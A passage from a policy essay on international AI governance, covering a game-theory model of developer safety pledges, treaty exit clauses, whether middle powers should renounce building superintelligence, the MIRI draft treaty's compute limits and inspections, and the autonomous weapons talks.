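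The pledge produced better results than punishing everyone. When the risk was low, most developers refused to sign and took risks openly. In the lower part of the middle range, those that signed and punished cheats did best. At higher risks, most developers worked safely without needing a pledge. The punishers succeeded because they took the same risks as any developer that refused to sign, so a rival could never exploit them. They also got the benefits of mutual safety when they dealt with each other.

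The results depended heavily on the punishment. Cheating became more common when punishers had to give up a lot to punish others. The results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing, although a weaker penalty made the middle range less safe. Han and colleagues conclude that voluntary pledges need enforcement, which most of the AI pledges in the previous section lacked.

But enforcement would be harder in practice than in the model. In the main case, punishment cuts a cheating developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, which makes it slower than an honest one. Few regulators could slow a leading AI company that much. Developers in the model also learn about cheating during the race, whereas outsiders may struggle to tell whether a real company has skipped a safety test. Han and colleagues suggest that legal contracts could enforce the pledges, but they think a global race would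 probably need an international institution, which doesn't exist.

In the model, a disaster harms only the developer that caused it, which is why a 30% chance of disaster can count as good for the group. If a disaster could kill people who had never joined the race, society would want safety at much lower risks, and letting developers opt out would look far less attractive. In the earlier model on which this one builds, the range in which developers choose safety on their own disappears as more of them join the race.

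The temptation to cheat also stays the same in the model. In a real race it can grow, so a sanction that would deter a company from cheating halfway through may not deter it near the end.

### The case for an easier exit

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has argued that a commitment can be too hard to leave. In *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001), she explains that governments often limit how long a treaty lasts because they don't know who will gain most from it and fear being stuck with a bad bargain. A limited term lets them try the treaty, learn how the benefits are divided, and renegotiate.

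One of her cases is the NPT. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union proposed that it last forever. Italy, West Germany and others objected to binding themselves permanently in a field that was changing so fast. The negotiators settled on 25 years, after which members would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 the members made it permanent. Without the time limit, some important countries might have refused to join.

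A fixed bargain can also suit later circumstances badly. Suppose two countries sign a treaty expecting each to gain 5 a year, but one ends up with 9 and the other with 1. If the second country could get 2 a year outside the treaty, it will want to leave. Both do better if they renegotiate and split the benefits 7 to 3. Koremenos points out that renegotiating uses up resources, so governments shouldn't do it too often. A longer term also makes sense when chance events make it hard to tell whether a treaty is unfair or one side has just had a few bad years.

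Koremenos's later book, *The Continent of International Law* (2016), examines a random sample of more than 200 agreements and finds that governments choose such terms to suit the problems they face. An escape clause, for example, lets a government suspend a duty in an emergency and resume it afterwards. Without one, a government under severe pressure may break its promise outright and may then be harder to bring back into the agreement.

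Ukraine's attempt to suspend the landmine convention supports this argument. A lawful escape clause could have required Ukraine to report where it laid mines and to clear them after the war. But a weapons ban that lapses whenever a member is attacked would do little good, since armies most want to use the banned weapon when they are under attack.

Time limits are risky for early commitments because renegotiation lets governments use what they have learned, including how much they could gain by defecting. Most of the great powers refused to renew the balloon ban, which had a time limit. The NPT also had one and was renewed in 1995, but that doesn't show that time limits are safe, because the Cold War had ended and many governments wanted nuclear weapons less than they had in the 1960s.

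An escape clause is less likely to be abused if whoever uses it has to give something up. Under the trade rules that governments adopted in 1947, a country could temporarily raise tariffs to protect an industry from a surge in imports, but its trading partners could retaliate if it didn't offer them something in return. That discouraged governments from inventing emergencies, and they could lower the tariff once the trouble had passed. Suspending a promise not to build a bomb or a dangerous AI system is harder to undo, because the country or company would still know how to build it after the emergency ended.

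## Should countries that cannot build dangerous AI commit now?

No country has built a superintelligent AI system, meaning one that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task, and most could not build one soon. If those countries promised not to build one, they would be committing early.

Calls for such promises grew in 2026. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed world leaders' calls at the UN for pacing and coordination, but also wanted "practical solutions".

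Whether countries should sign depends on what they would be renouncing. Promises that could slow the leading developers would require countries to give up a lot today, and the easiest promises to make would hardly slow anyone down.

### Who could sign, and what would they give up?

People who write about AI often call these countries middle powers, because they have some influence but much less than the United States or China. The research group Forethought has in mind the UK, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* counts Australia and Canada among them, and argues that it is now up to such countries to build international safety frameworks. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that they cannot match either superpower across the whole AI industry.

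They lack different things, as this rough comparison shows.

| Country | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral, a company that trains its own large models | The computing power of the American leaders |
| UK | Many researchers, and the headquarters of Google DeepMind | Control of DeepMind, which an American company owns |
| Taiwan | TSMC, which makes about 90% of the most advanced processors | A leading AI developer |
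| South Korea | Two of the three main makers of the memory that AI chips need | A leading AI developer |
| Netherlands | ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips | A leading AI developer |
| UAE | Its own models, and a 2025 deal to host a very large American-backed data centre campus | Chips it can buy without American permission |
| Most other countries | Access to downloaded models and rented chips | Nearly everything else |

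Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands each have part of the latent capability to build dangerous AI, but none has all of it. The fullest draft treaty on the subject is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. It estimates that if the United States and China both stopped, the next closest country would probably reach their level in a couple of years. This was a guess, made before the rapid progress of 2026.

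A country could promise not to build superintelligence, not to train AI models above a stated size, or not to host such training for others. Only the first is clearly an early commitment for everyone in the table. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. By their figures, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach that limit in two years. That is about 280,000 hours of work for a single chip, which would cost about $560,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. A thousand chips would finish the run in 12 days.

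Many universities could afford that. The UAE exceeded the proposed limit in 2023, when a state-backed institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B. The model has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly four times the limit. The institute rented the chips from Amazon, so it did not need its own data centre.

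### Downloads, rented chips and falling costs

A country has to decide to build a reactor or an enrichment plant before it can make bomb material, but it may come close to being able to build dangerous AI without making a comparable decision.

This is partly because some developers publish their models' weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above their limit by mid-2025, many with published weights. They accept that no treaty could stop people using these models. Their draft instead bans using more than 10²³ operations to retrain an older model, but that much retraining would cost only about $56,000 at the same assumed rent. Downloading a model brings a country closer to the frontier but not past it, because somebody else has already built that model.

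Rented computing creates a gap in any promise that covers only a country's own territory. A Brazilian company could train a model on chips in Texas without any large computers in Brazil. A useful promise would have to bind both the customer's country and the country where the chips are.

The computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability is also falling, by a factor of three each year according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. At that rate, if a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, an equally capable one would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much computing as two ordinary years of progress. The pace may now be faster than the historical average if, as Amodei believes, AI is helping to build its successors.

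A country that signs because it has no prospect of building dangerous AI could become able to build it within a few years just by waiting. That is a reason to commit early, but it also means the promise may face a real test much sooner than most nuclear promises did.

### What the MIRI draft would require

Scher and colleagues want a coalition led by the United States and China to stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers can show that it is safe, which might take decades. Their draft agreement would limit both the size of training runs and research into better training methods, because progress in either could make up for a halt in the other.

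| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer must submit its code and data, use only listed methods, and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Retraining a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ | Banned |

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, members would have to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared site. Inspectors would monitor these sites continuously with cameras and electricity measurements, and could rerun a sample of the work to check that the owner had described it truthfully. If inspectors couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to turn it off. They would also track new chips from the factory to a declared site.

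None of the draft's 15 articles sets out how a country joins. The main reward for joining is access to chips, which members would normally refuse to sell to outsiders. That is a strong incentive for a country that makes no chips itself.

Leaving would be much harder than leaving the NPT. A member would have to give 12 months' notice instead of three, and use those months to hand over or destroy its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. The draft also allows members to sabotage or bomb another country's attempt to build superintelligence if sanctions and diplomacy fail. Because this threat applies to countries that never joined as well as those that leave, it doesn't make leaving harder, but it does make staying out less attractive.

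The draft would give smaller members little say. The United States and China would be the first members of its executive council, and the council could amend the treaty by consensus among its own members. Other members could only make recommendations. A middle power that joined would be accepting both the present rules and any future ones written by the two countries with the most advanced AI.

### Plans that start without the superpowers

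Some researchers have designed a treaty that middle powers could begin on their own. It would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20% of both world economic output and world population. Members would then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. If a country outside the treaty pursued more dangerous research, members would jointly impose increasingly severe penalties, from targeted sanctions to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would claim a right of self-defence. The researchers hope that one superpower would eventually join to avoid isolation, and that the other would follow.

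The population requirement is harder to meet than it looks. The European Union, the UK, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia together produce well over a fifth of world output but have less than a tenth of the world's people. To meet it, they would need India to join, or several countries the size of Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. But no single country could delay the treaty, as Cuba and France once delayed Tlatelolco.

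The waiting rule also protects the first signatories, who would not have to impose sanctions on the United States while only five countries had signed. But the United States has plenty to offer, and it could press members one at a time to leave in exchange for a better deal.

Under a different plan, European countries, or any others willing, would found an international organisation to hold most of the world's advanced computing at a few secure sites. They would also announce in advance what kinds of AI development they would act to stop.

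*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes a more modest first step: countries would build the legal and technical means to halt AI development, called an Off Switch, before anyone has agreed to use it. Governments that disagree about the danger could still support this, much as people with different forecasts could support if-then commitments by companies.

Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that interest in cooperation is growing and that the British government should take the lead. But countries can cooperate without renouncing anything, and many middle powers may prefer to pool money and chips to build better AI of their own.

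### Why sign before it matters?

Most middle powers have little chance of being first to superintelligence, so they give up little by renouncing it now. If falling costs later make it a real option, the same governments may refuse to renounce it, like the party in the first section's worked example.

Inspection is also easier to begin early. If a country with three large data centres registered every chip from now on, inspectors would never have to reconstruct its past activity, as they had to attempt in South Africa. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret government AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but that governments might build them once they understood what AI could do. If inspections began after that, inspectors would have to persuade officials to reveal facilities they had already hidden.

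However, middle powers could easily sign the promise and then neglect the inspections, just as the Tlatelolco treaty's agency neglected its own. Registering chips would at least be cheap in countries that have few, and their governments may want the information anyway to plan electricity supplies or catch smugglers.

A group that moves first can also write rules that latecomers have to accept, if it controls something they need. The countries that first ratified the seabed mining rules had no such control, so they had to accept a rewrite. The members of an AI treaty would have more leverage if they included the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, since nobody can yet make the most advanced AI chips in quantity without those countries.

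### The autonomous weapons talks

Governments are already trying to agree on rules for another kind of AI, autonomous weapons, which some of them have already learned to build. On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, they agreed to spend the next two years developing rules for weapons that can find and attack targets with little or no human oversight, but left open whether the rules would be legally binding. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), an AFP report.

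The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook but didn't get them. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." Activists say armies have already used drones that strike targets independently in a few conflicts, though not widely.

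The same convention produced the ban on blinding lasers before armies had adopted them. Governments didn't simply start too late on autonomous weapons, because they have been discussing them for 13 years, since well before the current drones existed, without committing to anything. A weapon's military value probably matters at least as much as timing.

The countries that want binding rules could negotiate elsewhere. Supporters of the landmine ban did that in the 1990s, after the members of this convention failed to agree on one. They got a much stronger treaty, but without the United States or Russia. Middle powers negotiating a treaty on superintelligence would face the same choice between a weak text that everyone accepts and a strong one without the countries that matter most.

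### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

The MIRI draft borrows heavily from nuclear treaties. Scher and colleagues note that these precedents show such rules are politically possible, not that they will work for AI.

A nuclear bomb needs scarce material, which inspectors can weigh and account for. They can't account for software in the same way, because a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. Nor could a country prove that it had deleted every copy of a model.

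AI chips are a better counterpart to uranium because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make. They also wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so an embargo would gradually weaken a country that had stockpiled them. But the number of chips needed to train a given model keeps falling, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays roughly the same. If research continued at the usual pace, a limit of 16 chips would in two years allow training that takes 144 chips today. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research, though they like this part of their plan least.

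Very large data centres are nearly as visible as nuclear plants. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100-class chips from their size and electricity use. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Finding a site also doesn't reveal its use, since the same chips can switch from answering customers' questions to training a new model within a day. Enrichment plants also have two uses, but nuclear inspectors can check by measuring a sample.

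Monthly inspections could miss a banned training run, because a thousand chips could finish one in 12 days. The draft therefore relies on continuous on-site monitoring until engineers can build trustworthy controls into the chips. In 2025, Scher and colleagues expected that to take another two to five years.

The draft also assumes that running existing models is fairly safe and that the danger lies in training new ones. That was reasonable in August 2025, when it was not obvious that AI could do much to advance AI research, but it is doubtful now. If models already in use can speed up that research, inspectors would have to check what people ask the models to do, which is much more intrusive than measuring electricity.

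The most important difference may be commercial. Atomic bombs are not sold to the public, so South Africa had no customers to lose when it scrapped its arsenal. AI is useful to almost every business, so limits on it would create opponents in every country that signed. The nuclear bargain partly answers this problem, because it let countries have reactors if they gave up bombs. The MIRI draft likewise lets members keep using today's AI and build specialised systems for medicine or driving. But a more capable AI model is usually a better product, while a reactor does not improve as it gets closer to being a bomb.

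### The objections and their best replies

An obvious objection is that the countries building the most dangerous AI would not join the treaty. MIRI replies that a treaty can work without every country if its members control the chip supply, since outsiders could not get the chips to train the largest models. This is a good answer to worries about a few holdouts, but it assumes that the United States and China have joined. Without them, a promise by Canada or Kenya not to build superintelligence would not delay it.

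The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could do more by refusing to supply the leading developers. That would be a very different promise from not building dangerous AI, because they would immediately lose some of their biggest export industries. Taiwan also depends on the United States for its defence. Committing early would not make this promise any easier for these countries.

Forethought has a rival plan in which middle powers use their influence instead of renouncing anything. Forethought expects American companies to build superintelligence first, and fears that the United States could then produce as much as 99% of the world's output. On this view, while the United States still needs middle powers, they should help it stay ahead of China and ask for something in return. Signing a treaty too soon could lose them that leverage.

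Whether these countries should commit now depends on what they promise. Middle powers have leverage because the United States wants their chips, electricity and researchers, not because it fears they will build a rival superintelligence. They could therefore renounce building one and keep nearly all their bargaining power. They would lose much more by promising not to host or supply American companies, so it makes sense to withhold that promise until someone offers something valuable in return. The UAE got access to American reactors in return for giving up uranium enrichment, which it had already decided to do without.

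Signatories might also fall behind economically, and at the MIRI limit they probably would. If only middle powers signed, their companies could not legally spend $560,000 on a training run, while American and Chinese companies spent billions. A higher ceiling would avoid this. A treaty with a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, would probably restrict few if any companies outside the two superpowers today.

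However, any such number will soon be out of date. The MIRI draft lets its technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days, after which the executive council must approve. That is quick, but it leaves the decision to the United States and China. Middle powers could instead make the ceiling fall by two-thirds every year unless most members vote to keep it. If training methods keep improving at their past rate, this would hold the permitted level of ability roughly constant. Members that wanted a looser limit would have to win a vote, as with Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research. The yearly cut could still be too large or too small, since training methods don't improve at a steady rate.

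The hardest objection to answer is that an easy promise can give false comfort. Governments might announce a ban on superintelligence, take the credit, and stop working on the harder problem of persuading the United States and China. Inspection is the best protection, because a country that has to open its data centres is at least giving something up. A treaty could begin with a public register of large chip clusters and a duty to report big training runs, including those that members host for foreign companies. This would give governments useful information even if the ban never stopped anyone.

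Middle powers would still have to decide what to do about the superpowers, but they would have trained inspectors and working equipment to offer if the United States and China ever wanted to check on each other. The two superpowers might find it easier to accept a system that Brazil, Japan and the Netherlands had already tried than to design one during a crisis.
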